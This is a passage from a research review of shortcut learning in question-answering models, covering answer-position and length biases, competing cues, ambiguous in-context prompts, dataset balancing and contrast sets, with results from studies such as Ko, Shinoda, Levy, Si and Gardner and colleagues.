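BERT scored 47.6 points lower than it did when trained on the random sample of the same size, so the smaller training set can't explain the drop. It scored 85.81 on questions whose answer was in the first sentence, but only 12.12 on the others. It had evidently learned to predict answers near the beginning of the passage.

The last two rows show how position and length are connected. When Ko and colleagues cut each training passage to its first sentence, the answer could be anywhere in the text that BERT saw, so position no longer helped to find it. BERT's score recovered to 81.18, even though it had trained on single sentences and was tested on whole paragraphs. The harm therefore came mainly from training on passages that contained text that never held the answer, and the change in length did little harm by itself. Shuffling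 the sentences, which kept the passages at their full length, worked about equally well.

The models probably learn the answer's word position rather than its sentence number. BERT's F1 was 43.14 after training on answers from the second sentence, 52.89 for the third and 58.01 for the fourth, although these training sets were progressively smaller. Later sentences start at less predictable word positions because the lengths of all the sentences before them vary.

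Passage length also limits where the answer can be. A three-sentence passage can't have its answer in the fourth sentence, which is partly why SQuAD has fewer answers in later sentences. A model that uses only the first sentence will also do worse on longer passages. If answers were spread evenly over n sentences, the first would contain 1/n of them, or half in a two-sentence passage and a tenth in a ten-sentence one. To separate the effect of length from that of position, researchers can keep the passage the same length and move the sentence with the answer.

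Ko and colleagues' result shows that models readily learn a position shortcut when it consistently works on the training data, but not that position inflates ordinary SQuAD scores. After training on all of SQuAD, BERT scored 88.68 on questions with the answer in the first sentence and 88.61 on the rest. A third of the answers are in the first sentence, but this doesn't seem to have been enough to bias BERT against answers elsewhere.

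The effect also occurs in other datasets, though its direction varies. On NewsQA, BERT scored 27.99 after training on 17,000 questions with the answer in the first sentence, and 56.15 after training on 17,000 with the answer later. On Natural Questions, with 40,000 examples in each group, it scored higher after training on first-sentence answers (56.79) than on later ones (49.59). Both scores were far below the 78.79 it reached with the full training set, so training without first-sentence answers can lower the score as much as training only on them.

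### Padded inputs and the drift towards "false"

Naturally short and long passages may differ in ways other than length. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) avoided this problem in *Same Task, More Tokens* by keeping the question and the relevant facts fixed and adding irrelevant text.

The FLenQA dataset has 300 true/false questions, each of which requires two facts. The correct answer is "true" for half of them. In one example, the facts are that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and the question is whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. A language model expanded each fact into a paragraph without adding new information. The researchers then padded the paragraphs to lengths between about 250 and 3,000 tokens with passages from books or paragraphs from other questions in the dataset.

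The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, fell from 92% with only the two relevant paragraphs to 68% with an input of 3,000 tokens, which was well below the models' maximum input length. Most models did better when the two paragraphs were next to each other, and often best when they came last. But accuracy fell with length wherever the paragraphs were, so position alone can't explain the drop.

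Levy and colleagues also lengthened the input by repeating the two relevant paragraphs. Accuracy still fell as the input grew, even though the models no longer had to search for those paragraphs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy than with irrelevant padding, which suggests that distraction from the irrelevant text caused part of their usual loss. Padding with book passages generally lowered accuracy more than padding with paragraphs from the same task, which is surprising because unrelated text might seem easier to ignore.

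With longer inputs, some models answered "false" more often, and some more often replied that they didn't have enough information, which counted as wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy in most cases, but accuracy still fell as inputs got longer. Some models began to give the answer before the reasoning, and wrong answers were more common when they did.

The drift towards "false" is a response bias that changes with length. The models can't have learned it from the dataset, whose answers are balanced at every length. Because of this bias, the drop in accuracy overstates how much the models failed to understand. Suppose a model is right on 50% of the "true" questions and 86% of the "false" ones at 3,000 tokens. Its accuracy is 68%, but changing the threshold between the two answers, as RBCorr does for "yes" and "no", might recover part of the loss.

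The drift towards "no" that Levy and colleagues found probably explains little about BoolQ scores. A similar drift would lower scores more on BoolQ, where most answers are "yes", but BoolQ's passages average only 108 tokens, and the clear decline in Levy and colleagues' test came beyond 500. The drift is a greater concern for datasets such as Natural Questions, where the system may have to read a whole web page.

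### Does length alone still harm newer models?

In Levy and colleagues' test, a model could fail because it didn't find the facts or because it couldn't use them. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these causes. They put the information needed for a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of padding in between. They separately asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word.

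With essays as padding, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than without padding. Replacing the essays with blank spaces generally made the drop smaller but didn't eliminate it. The researchers then masked the padding so that the model couldn't attend to it. At 30,000 tokens, Llama still lost between 19.6 and 50 points on four tasks, and Mistral 7B lost between 7.9 and 34.

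Masking removes the distraction but leaves a gap of 30,000 positions between the information and the question. A model may have seen few such gaps in training, so the result could be due to the unfamiliar distance as much as to length. Du and colleagues therefore also put the blank spaces before the information, so that the information and the question were adjacent. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, so distance isn't the whole explanation. However, thousands of blank spaces are also an unusual input.

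Larger commercial models were less affected. With 30,000 blank spaces inserted, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU, 7.0 points on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and none on a task that required adding three numbers. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. The published results for Claude are the same to the decimal on two tasks, which looks like a copying error.

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested newer models that write out long reasoning before answering. They gave each model a problem on its own, then the same problem after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays. The table shows accuracy on IMOAnswerBench (400 olympiad mathematics problems) and GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions). The last column shows how much the amount of reasoning changed on the mathematics problems.

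| Model | Mathematics, alone | Mathematics, after Shakespeare | Science, alone | Science, after Shakespeare | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 85.1% | 82.1% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 84.1% | 82.6% | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 78.3% | 57.6% | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 89.6% | 89.6% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 81.6% | 78.0% | −21% |

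Irrelevant text can still harm recent models, but the effect varies greatly. gpt-oss-120b lost 20.7 points on the science questions, while Gemini 3 Flash lost none there and 2.5 points in mathematics, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, which were examined more closely, lost points mostly on problems of medium or high difficulty. A benchmark of easy reading questions might therefore show little effect.

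The models didn't seem to confuse the added Shakespeare text with the problem. When Rodionov and colleagues read the reasoning of an older model, Qwen3-32B, they found only brief remarks that the text was irrelevant. The biggest change was that the model checked its work less. On a set of mathematics problems, the added text shortened the reasoning before the model's first candidate answer by 12.4% and the reasoning after it by 36.1%.

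To test whether the added text itself caused this, they took reasoning that was almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue from there. The conditions differed only in the amount of irrelevant text before the problem. The model stopped within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with about 16,000. With added text, it also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often.

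This is good evidence that irrelevant text makes some models stop checking too early, which would make problems harder without favouring any particular answer. The accuracy figures from 2025 and 2026 don't show which wrong answers the models chose, so they can't show whether newer models also drift towards "false" or "no". Repeating Levy and colleagues' test on current models and counting the "true" and "false" answers at each length would show whether they do.

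## Which cue a model follows when several fit

The earlier passage about Marta Lind begins "Marta Lind opened a bakery in Halden in 1931" and mentions no other date. A system asked when she opened a bakery in Halden can find the answer by reading the passage. It can also pick the only date (type matching), look in the first sentence (answer position) or look in the sentence that shares the most words with the question (word matching). Each method gives 1931, so the correct answer doesn't show which one the system used. To find out, researchers need questions on which the methods give different answers.

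### Training on examples that fit every shortcut

For each shortcut, Shinoda and colleagues wrote a fixed rule that sorts a dataset into shortcut examples, where the shortcut gives the right answer, and anti-shortcut examples, where it doesn't. For answer position, the rule checks whether the answer is in the first sentence. For word matching, it checks whether the answer is in the sentence that shares the longest unbroken run of words with the question. For type matching, the rule uses the count of candidate phrases described earlier. A partial-input baseline could also sort the examples, but the result would depend on the choice of model and on randomness in its training.

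They then trained BERT and RoBERTa only on examples that all three shortcuts solve, taken either from SQuAD or from Natural Questions. Since every shortcut worked on every training example, none of them had an advantage in frequency. The test examples were ones that only a single shortcut solves. Here is an invented example of this kind:

*Marta Lind founded a bread shop in 1931. Her sister had her own bakery by 1958.*

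The question is when Marta Lind started her own bakery. Answer position leads to 1931, which is correct. Word matching leads to the second sentence because it contains "her own bakery". Type matching doesn't distinguish between the two dates.

On both datasets, BERT and RoBERTa scored highest throughout training on examples where only the answer-position shortcut works, and their scores on these examples rose steeply in the first few hundred steps. But both models also did better on examples where only word matching or only type matching works than on examples where no shortcut does, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts. RoBERTa did better than BERT on the examples that no shortcut solves, although nothing in its training had required more than a shortcut. The two models have the same architecture, so the difference must come from their pre-training.

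The test groups contain different questions, so one group could be easier for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. This is probably not a serious problem for answer position, because Ko and colleagues found that BERT, when trained on all of SQuAD, did equally well on answers inside and outside the first sentence.

The cue a model prefers can depend on how long it has trained. Shinoda and colleagues compared two shortcuts for multiple-choice questions on RACE and on ReClor, a dataset that requires logical reasoning. One is to pick an option that contains a telltale word, the one with the highest z-statistic ("and" in RACE, "a" in ReClor). The other is to pick the option with the largest share of its words in the passage and question. The models relied more on word overlap early in training and more on the telltale word by the end. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that these models can compare the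 words of two texts from the start but need hundreds of training steps to learn that "and" is common in correct options.

To explain the preferences, the researchers examined the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They trained a separate model for each shortcut, moved its weights in two random directions and plotted how the loss changed. The loss was lower, and stayed low over a wider area, around the models that used answer position or the telltale word. Training may be more likely to end in such a wide, deep basin. But two random directions show very little of a space with more than a hundred million dimensions, so the plots are only suggestive.

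### Measuring ease of learning in bits

Shinoda and colleagues also used minimum description length to measure how easily a model learns each shortcut. Suppose two people have the same questions and passages, but only one has the answers and wants to send them to the other. If both use the same model to predict the answers, sending an answer to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. An answer with a probability of one quarter takes two bits, and one with a probability close to 1 takes almost none.

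The sender transmits the answers in portions, which grow from 0.1% of the dataset to half of it. After each portion, both people train the model afresh on all the answers sent so far and use it for the next portion. The total cost is

L = Σᵢ Σₙ −log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ, θᵢ)

Here yₙ is the correct answer to example xₙ, and θᵢ is the model's weights after training on the first i portions. The inner sum covers the examples in the next portion. For the first portion, the model assigns every answer the same probability. The total is small if the model soon learns to predict the answers.

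The table gives the totals in thousands of bits, averaged over five runs. Each row covers examples that only the named shortcut solves.

| Dataset | Shortcut that works | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Answer position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| SQuAD | Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| Natural Questions | Answer position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Natural Questions | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
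| Natural Questions | Type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Telltale word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| RACE | Lexical overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| ReClor | Telltale word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ReClor | Lexical overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Totals for different datasets aren't comparable, because the sets ranged from 300 examples for ReClor to 4,000 for Natural Questions. Within a dataset, the results mostly match the preferences in the first experiment. The clearest case is RACE. A blind guess among four options takes two bits, so a model that learned nothing would need 6,000 bits for the 3,000 questions. BERT needed only about 520 when the telltale word worked, or 0.17 bits per question, compared with 4,160 when overlap worked. On ReClor, a model that learned nothing would need 600 bits. BERT needed 550 when overlap worked, so it had hardly learned to use overlap from the 300 questions.

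The evidence is weaker for SQuAD. BERT's totals for answer position and word matching are close, and word matching was easier than answer position for RoBERTa. The measure also reflects anything else that makes a group of questions easy, such as short passages, so a low total may not come from the shortcut.

### How many anti-shortcut examples even out the scores

In their last experiment, Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on different proportions of shortcut and anti-shortcut examples, keeping the training set at 5,000 examples for SQuAD and 4,000 for RACE. When all the training examples were shortcut examples, BERT scored much higher on shortcut examples than on anti-shortcut ones. The table shows the share of anti-shortcut training examples at which the two scores became equal.

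| Shortcut | Share at which the scores are equal |
|---|---|
| Answer position | 0.7 |
| Telltale word | 0.8 |
| Lexical overlap | 0.9 |
| Word matching | No such share |
| Type matching | No such share |

The score on shortcut examples fell when the shares were larger than these. For word matching and type matching, BERT did better on shortcut examples than on anti-shortcut examples at almost every proportion. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the proportions isn't enough for these two, and that the easier a shortcut is to learn, the fewer anti-shortcut examples it takes to counter it.

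In SQuAD's ordinary training set, about two thirds of the answers come after the first sentence, which is close to the 0.7 in the table. This may be why Ko and colleagues found no position bias after training on the full set.

But a model with equal scores may still be using a cue. If overlap were unrelated to the answer, the option with the most overlap would be correct in a quarter of RACE's questions, and the share of anti-shortcut examples would be 0.75. At a share of 0.9, that option is correct only 10% of the time, so overlap is evidence against an option. BERT may have learned to avoid options with high overlap, which may have cancelled out some other advantage of the shortcut examples.

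Unequal scores don't prove reliance on a shortcut either. A passage with a single date is easier for any reader who is unsure of the answer, because there is no other date to confuse with the right one. Some of the lasting gap for type matching is therefore probably due to a difference in difficulty.

### Easy questions first

A fairer comparison would use an easy and a hard version of the same question. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built two datasets of such pairs from SQuAD.

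The first, with 7,072 pairs, tests type matching. One question is when Luther graduated. In the hard version, the passage says that he entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506, so the system has to connect "graduate" with receiving a degree. In the easy version, the researchers deleted every sentence that contained only other dates, so 1506 is the only date left.

The second dataset, with 8,514 pairs, tests word matching. In one hard version, the question is why certain "defections" occur, and the passage says that most of "these errors" are caused by economic or financial factors. The easy version also includes the original sentence, which repeats the question's wording. The researchers paraphrased text for both datasets by translating it from English into German, then Chinese, then back into English. They checked 80 questions by hand and found that 76 were answerable.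 Of the 36 answerable hard questions, 30 required recognising the paraphrase.

Lai and colleagues first trained BERT on only the easy versions or only the hard ones. On the type-matching dataset, BERT reached an F1 of 90% on its training questions after 250 steps with the easy versions and 350 with the hard ones. They also limited how many numbers from its last layer BERT could use to answer. It needed 96 to reach 91% on the easy versions and 384 on the hard ones. The second dataset gave similar results.

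They then mixed the easy and hard versions in the training data. When all the training questions were hard, BiDAF, the older recurrent network, scored 69% on the hard test questions of the type-matching dataset. When 90% were easy, its score on those hard test questions was 55%, while its score on easy ones stayed fairly steady. So BiDAF could learn the paraphrases but learned them less well when few training questions required them.

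In every training mixture, the score on easy questions rose first, opening a gap over the score on hard questions. With 10% easy questions in training, BiDAF's gap peaked at 27 points and then shrank to 24. With 90%, its score on the hard questions hardly changed for the next 800 steps. Lai and colleagues argue that once a shortcut solves most of the training set, the few remaining errors provide little training signal for learning anything harder.

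This account is plausible, but the shortcut isn't the only difference between the versions. The easy passages are shorter in the first dataset and contain the answer twice in the second, so even a system that reads properly would learn them faster. Also, 90% is far more than the roughly one-fifth of SQuAD's questions that type matching alone can solve, though it is close to the 84% that Sugawara and colleagues classed as "easy".

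### Sixteen ambiguous examples

Prompting doesn't train a model on the dataset, so any preference for a cue must come from the model's earlier training and the prompt. To measure such preferences, Si and colleagues wrote prompts with examples that fit two tasks equally well.

On BoolQ, the two tasks were to answer the question and to report some other feature, such as whether the question contains "same as". Each prompt had 16 examples labelled 1 or 0. In the eight examples labelled 1, the answer was "yes" and the question contained "same as". In the eight labelled 0, the answer was "no" and the question didn't contain the phrase. Nothing else in the prompt explained the labels.

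The model then labelled 1,200 test items on which the tasks conflict. In half of them the answer is "yes" without the phrase, and in the other half it is "no" with the phrase. If h is one of the two tasks and f(x) is the model's label for item x, the accuracy on h is the share of items for which

f(x) = h(x)

The two accuracies add up to 100% because each label fits exactly one task. Si and colleagues averaged the results over three sets of examples. They also shuffled the examples to reduce the effect of order, and used a form of the blank-input calibration described earlier to reduce any bias towards one label.

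The researchers tested two versions of GPT-3 in January 2023. The older one, davinci, had only general pre-training, while text-davinci-002 had further training to follow instructions. The table shows how often each model's label matched the second feature instead of the answer. For the "disambiguated" columns, the researchers replaced half of the 16 examples with ones whose label matched the answer but not the feature.

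| Second feature | davinci, ambiguous | davinci, disambiguated | text-davinci-002, ambiguous | text-davinci-002, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening word: "is/was" or "do/does/did" | 60.2% | 36.5% | 20.3% | 22.8% |
| All question words occur in the passage | 58.9% | 44.9% | 28.7% | 22.4% |
| Question contains "same as" | 66.0% | 50.7% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Passage longer than 50 words | 62.2% | 51.6% | 25.4% | 21.3% |

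Si and colleagues conclude that davinci tends to prefer the second feature, while text-davinci-002 tends to prefer the answer. They suggest that instruction training may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks, though the two models also differ in their pre-training data.

The labels text-davinci-002 gave matched the feature in a fifth to a third of cases, but most of these matches were probably mistakes in answering the BoolQ question rather than reliance on the feature. On these items, every wrong answer to the question counts as following the feature, so a model that ignored the feature and answered 75% of the questions correctly would appear to follow it 25% of the time. In the disambiguated prompts, the feature matched the label in only half of the examples, so it could not help predict the label. The model's labels still matched the feature 23.5% of the time on average, compared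 with 26.6% for the ambiguous prompts.

The feature clearly affected davinci, since errors or random guesses wouldn't normally push its rate above 50%. Its average rate fell from 61.8% to 45.9% when the researchers disambiguated the prompt. But a rate of 45.9% means that davinci answered only 54.1% of the BoolQ questions correctly, barely better than chance. It may have followed the feature mainly because it couldn't yet do the other task from such a bare prompt.

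The other datasets in the study fit this explanation. On film and restaurant reviews, where sentiment is easy to recognise, even davinci labelled by sentiment in 89.3% of cases. On MNLI, which is harder, it followed the second feature in 68.1%.

### Instructions, label words and explanations

Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards either answering the question or reporting the feature, by adding an instruction, replacing the labels 1 and 0 with meaningful words, or following each example with a short explanation of its label. The next table gives the averages over the four BoolQ features. The first two columns show how often the models gave the correct answer when the prompt favoured answering, and the last two show how often they reported the feature when the prompt favoured reporting it.

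| Change to the prompt | davinci, answer | text-davinci-002, answer | davinci, feature | text-davinci-002, feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 73.4% | 61.8% | 26.6% |
| Instruction | 43.4% | 78.8% | 56.1% | 36.7% |
| Meaningful labels | 68.8% | 81.4% | 61.5% | 55.7% |
| Explanations | 66.8% | 82.0% | 66.4% | 53.1% |
| Half of the examples disambiguated | 54.1% | 76.5% | 70.1% | 35.2% |

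Labelling the examples "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0 was enough to raise davinci's accuracy from 38.2% to 68.8%, more than the eight disambiguated examples did. The model evidently had some ability to answer BoolQ questions that it didn't show with the numeric labels. Instructions helped davinci little, and when told to report the feature, it did so less often than before.

The averages hide large differences between the features. With the labels "be" and "do", text-davinci-002 reported the opening word in 99.9% of cases, but with an explicit instruction to do so, it did in only 16.5%. For overlap, meaningful labels lowered its rate from 28.7% to 21.5%. Si and colleagues suspect that models find overlap harder to recognise, but the choice of labels may also explain the result. For overlap and "same as", the labels were "yes" and "no", which are also natural answers to a BoolQ question.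 "Be" and "do" can't answer one, and neither can "long" and "short", which raised the rate for passage length from 25.4% to 64.0%. But explanations also worked poorly for overlap (35.5%), so the labels probably aren't the only reason.

These experiments measure which task a model prefers when the examples fit more than one. They don't show a flaw in BoolQ, because the researchers created each correlation by choosing the examples. They also don't show that such features affect an ordinary BoolQ score, since an evaluator would normally tell the model to answer the question, and randomly drawn examples would rarely all fit a second task.

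### Where the four BoolQ features come from

Si and colleagues describe the four features as "potential spurious features in QA that have been documented in prior work", and cite Pezeshkpour and colleagues and Shinoda and colleagues. The cited papers support this only in part:

| Feature | In Pezeshkpour and colleagues | In Shinoda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Opening word of a yes/no question | Not covered | Not covered |
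| Lexical overlap | Only for pairs of sentences (MNLI and HANS) | For extractive and multiple-choice questions |
| "Is X the same as Y" | For BoolQ, with no correlation with the answer | Not covered |
| Passage length | Not covered | Not covered |

Shinoda and colleagues use question words only for type matching, which doesn't apply to yes/no questions. Their definition of overlap also differs from the one in the BoolQ test, which checks whether the passage contains all of the question's words.

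The original BoolQ paper, in which Clark and colleagues report the correlation, would have been a better source for overlap in BoolQ. The citation gives no evidence that the opening word or passage length correlates with the answer, so it would be a mistake to cite the experiment as evidence that BoolQ contains these cues.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the BoolQ test on a newer model. A repeat would be easier to interpret now, because several models answer about 90% of BoolQ's questions correctly. Misreading would account for only about 10% of the conflicts, so following the feature much more often than that would be clear evidence of a preference.

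*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the original finding that GPT models tend to follow sentiment rather than features such as single words, but it appears to credit the wrong paper. It names a 2023 work by Wei and colleagues, and Si and colleagues describe a paper by Jerry Wei and others from that year as a study of flipped and unrelated labels.

In the closest partial replication, *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) gave 16 examples from two-label datasets to five open models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They chose the eight longest examples for one label and the eight shortest for the other. The models then did worse on test items whose length didn't match the examples with the same label. On a paraphrase dataset, Llama 3 8B's accuracy differed more between short and long items than it did with randomly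 chosen examples.

Llama 3 8B began to use the length cue with about eight examples, and the effect usually grew with more. Schoch and Ji also compared four versions of OPT, an older model, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and found no consistent effect of model size. On HANS, an average length difference of about three words between examples with different labels was enough to produce the effect. These models were small and the two datasets discussed most are designed to be difficult, so the models may have relied on length because they couldn't do the intended task well, as davinci may have done on BoolQ.

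*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) handles this problem better because it also tests whether the model can learn the harder rule. GPT-4 was given labelled strings of five binary digits. Under the simple rule, the label is the first digit. Under the complex rule, it is the majority among the second, fourth and fifth digits. For the string 10110, the simple rule gives 1 and the complex rule gives 0. When both rules fitted all the examples, GPT-4 followed the simple one on strings like this. It followed the complex rule when only that rule fitted, so it was able to learn it. In a reading task, following the cue is often simpler than reading the passage, though this may not be true for a model trained on many reading questions.

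Models that reason at length before answering can also settle on a rule that fits the examples only by accident. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes one case, a visual puzzle in which a grey template determines the shape to complete. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 instead proposed deleting the most common colour, which picked out the template only because grey happened to be the most common colour in every example.

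*Caliper* (2026) addresses a related question, how much models rely on the wording of causal-reasoning problems, by comparing their accuracy on two versions of the problems. The gap in accuracy didn't close as models grew from 14 billion to 671 billion parameters. On three benchmarks, the reasoning model R1 had gaps of 3.2, 15.7 and 15.1 points, while large models without such reasoning averaged 6.7, 29.6 and 18.0. Reasoning seems to reduce the reliance on wording without removing it, but this evidence comes from a single reasoning model. *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, which found that models rely on sentence structure, tested no reasoning models.

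*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) repeats the basic design of Shinoda and colleagues with models trained on artificial problems. During training, a planted signal always agreed with the answer. In one version, the signal was whether the answer appeared at an even or odd position in the model's written working. When the test problems broke this link, models trained to write out their steps usually gave the answer the signal indicated. A recursive model, which works on one part of a problem at a time, stayed accurate. But the task design hid the signal from this model, so its accuracy doesn't show that it would use the intended computation if the cue were visible.

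## What balancing, contrast sets and debiasing achieve

If a model has learned that questions beginning with "did" usually have the answer "yes", researchers can respond in three main ways. They can change the training data so that the pattern disappears, write test questions that don't follow the pattern, or change how they train the model.

### Balancing the answers

Balancing means adding or removing examples until all answers are equally common. Researchers can balance the whole dataset or balance separately within each value of a cue. The table shows an invented dataset of 600 yes/no questions and two ways of cutting it to 400.

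| | Original | Balanced overall | Balanced within each opening word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with "did" | 300 yes, 100 no | 150 yes, 100 no | 100 yes, 100 no |
| Questions with "can" | 100 yes, 100 no | 50 yes, 100 no | 100 yes, 100 no |
| All questions | 400 yes, 200 no | 200 yes, 200 no | 200 yes, 200 no |
| Accuracy of always answering "yes" | 66.7% | 50% | 50% |
| Best accuracy from the opening word alone | 66.7% | 62.5% | 50% |

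In the original data, knowing a question's opening word doesn't improve the guess, just as knowing the topic doesn't in BoolQ. Balancing the dataset as a whole removes half of the "yes" questions at random. This lowers the majority baseline to 50%, but it also makes the opening word useful, since "no" is now the better guess for questions that start with "can". Only balancing the answers within each opening word removes both the advantage of guessing the majority answer and the advantage of knowing the opening word.

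The same thing would happen in DaNetQA, where the answer is "yes" for 78% of all questions but only 54.7% of those about war. If someone discarded "yes" questions at random until the two answers were equally common, only about 25% of the remaining war questions would have the answer "yes", which would make the topic a strong cue.

Balancing by removal also discards a lot of data. On BoolQ, equalising the answers overall would remove about a quarter of the questions. Balancing within every combination of thirteen opening words, two passage lengths and two levels of lexical overlap would split the 9,400 training questions into 52 groups averaging about 180, and each further two-valued cue would double the number of groups. Adding examples avoids the loss, as in VQA v2, which has a second image for each question, but people have to produce them. Equal numbers may also not be enough, because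 the share of anti-shortcut examples that evened out BERT's scores differed between shortcuts.

### Can a dataset be too balanced?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words is not enough, but that balancing everything goes too far. They illustrate the first point with a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced for single words. A model can still label every phrase correctly by memorising the word pairs, but it will then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

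Balancing word pairs as well can remove the information needed to answer. Suppose the task is to decide whether two binary digits differ. Neither digit alone predicts the answer, but the pair determines it. Balancing the pairs would mean labelling 01 "different" half of the time and "same" the other half, which leaves nothing to learn. Similarly, a question with its passage is a combination of features, and balancing it would require the same question and passage to appear equally often with "yes" and "no".

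They add that some correlations are worth learning even if they sometimes mislead. In 2022, a system asked without any other context who the president of the United States was should have answered Joe Biden, although the answer would be different if the conversation were about 2019 or a television series. A model that had never learned such defaults could not answer questions like this when the context is incomplete.

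Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument from total balance describes an extreme, whereas their main target, *Competency Problems*, recommends balance only on single features. They leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would work, and they accept that balancing can remove some spurious cues and improve generalisation. Their point about defaults also has less force for a benchmark with passages, because when the passage supplies the context, the benchmark is supposed to test whether the model uses it.

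Joshi and colleagues reply more specifically that the effect of balancing depends on the feature. In MNLI, they tested an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks they had added to some hypotheses, and lexical overlap, which is often necessary for the label but not sufficient. For each feature, they balanced the labels separately among examples with and without it, then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other.

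Performance was similar on both groups with the exclamation marks, but models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap hadn't predicted the label during training. High-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. "It stayed cold for the whole week" implies "It stayed cold for the entire week" because of what the words mean, but inferring that a man in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires geography. Training on a single group is a harsher condition than ordinary balancing, which would include both. Still, the result shows that a model can fail on unfamiliar examples after balancing has removed the correlation.

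Balanced labels also don't guarantee that a model ignores the cue. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) cites a proof by Aahlad Puli and colleagues that a cue can be independent of the label overall and still be informative once the rest of the input is known. For example, "did" might predict "yes" in long passages and "no" in short ones, with the two effects cancelling out overall.

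Filtering is a common alternative to balancing by hand. Dataset makers train a model and discard the examples it solves easily. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the result as an arms race. On HellaSWAG, a filtered dataset about how everyday situations continue, the best score rose from 47% to 93%, and on DROP the F1 rose from 47 to 88. They suspect that larger models learned subtler cues, although better reading comprehension would also raise the scores.

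"On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing" recommends letting models decline to answer instead of relying on balancing. In its example, a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews classified the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, probably because of "great" or "surprise". The sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film. The paper acknowledges that this is a single example, but the concern applies to BoolQ too. BoolQ leaves out unanswerable questions, so a model trained on it never learns to decline.

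### Contrast sets

A contrast set tests whether a model's answer changes when it should, without changing the training data. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, propose that a dataset's makers make small edits to some of their test examples, usually so that the correct answer changes. They advise against using a model to choose the edits, because the set would then reflect that model's weaknesses.

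One of their BoolQ examples has a passage about Deion Sanders, a professional football and baseball player. It mentions that he took part in the 1992 World Series with the Atlanta Braves. The answer to the original question, "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?", is "no". The answer to the edited question, "Did Deion Sanders ever play in a world series?", is "yes". The passage, its length and the opening word are the same for both questions, so a model that relied only on these would give the same answer twice and get exactly one question right.

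Other edits control the cues less well. In another example, the passage says that the White House has been the home of every president since John Adams in 1800. Changing the question from "Does the president live in the White House?" to "Did George Washington live in the White House?" changes the answer from "yes" to "no", but it also changes the opening word and leaves fewer of the question's words in the passage. Since BoolQ questions with high overlap tend to have the answer "yes", a model that relied on overlap could get both questions right.

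For BoolQ, one annotator wrote 339 edited questions based on 70 originals and another checked them, which took about 16 hours. The researchers then tested a RoBERTa-base model that they had trained on BoolQ's ordinary training set:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original test questions | 86.1% |
| Accuracy on the edited questions | 71.1% |
| Consistency: sets with every answer right, including the original | 59.0% |

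Each set has almost five edited questions on average. If the model's errors had been scattered at random, only about 17% of the sets would have had none, so the errors must have clustered. If the sets were of similar size, the model got about 70% of the edited questions wrong in the sets where it made any errors. A model that often repeated its original answer after an edit would produce this pattern.

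The 15-point drop could come from a general leaning towards "yes" rather than from cues in the individual questions. If every edit reversed the answer and the originals had BoolQ's yes rate, only about 38% of the edited questions would have the answer "yes". The invented model from earlier, which gets 90% of "yes" questions and 60% of "no" questions right, would then fall from 78.6% to 71.4%. Such a leaning would still be a weakness of the model.

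The edited questions might also be harder. Gardner and colleagues tested people on four of their ten datasets, not including BoolQ. Human scores fell by at most 3 points on three of them. On Quoref, a reading dataset that requires working out what pronouns and similar expressions refer to, human scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's fell by 15.1.

Many DROP questions are comparisons that ask which of two events happened first, and these questions typically follow the order of the paragraph. The researchers swapped the events in the question or the passage, or swapped their dates. A model with an F1 of 79.9 on DROP's ordinary test set scored 47.3 on a sample of about 25 such edits, compared with 67.5 on edits that added a reasoning step. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that the model relied on the order of events in the text.

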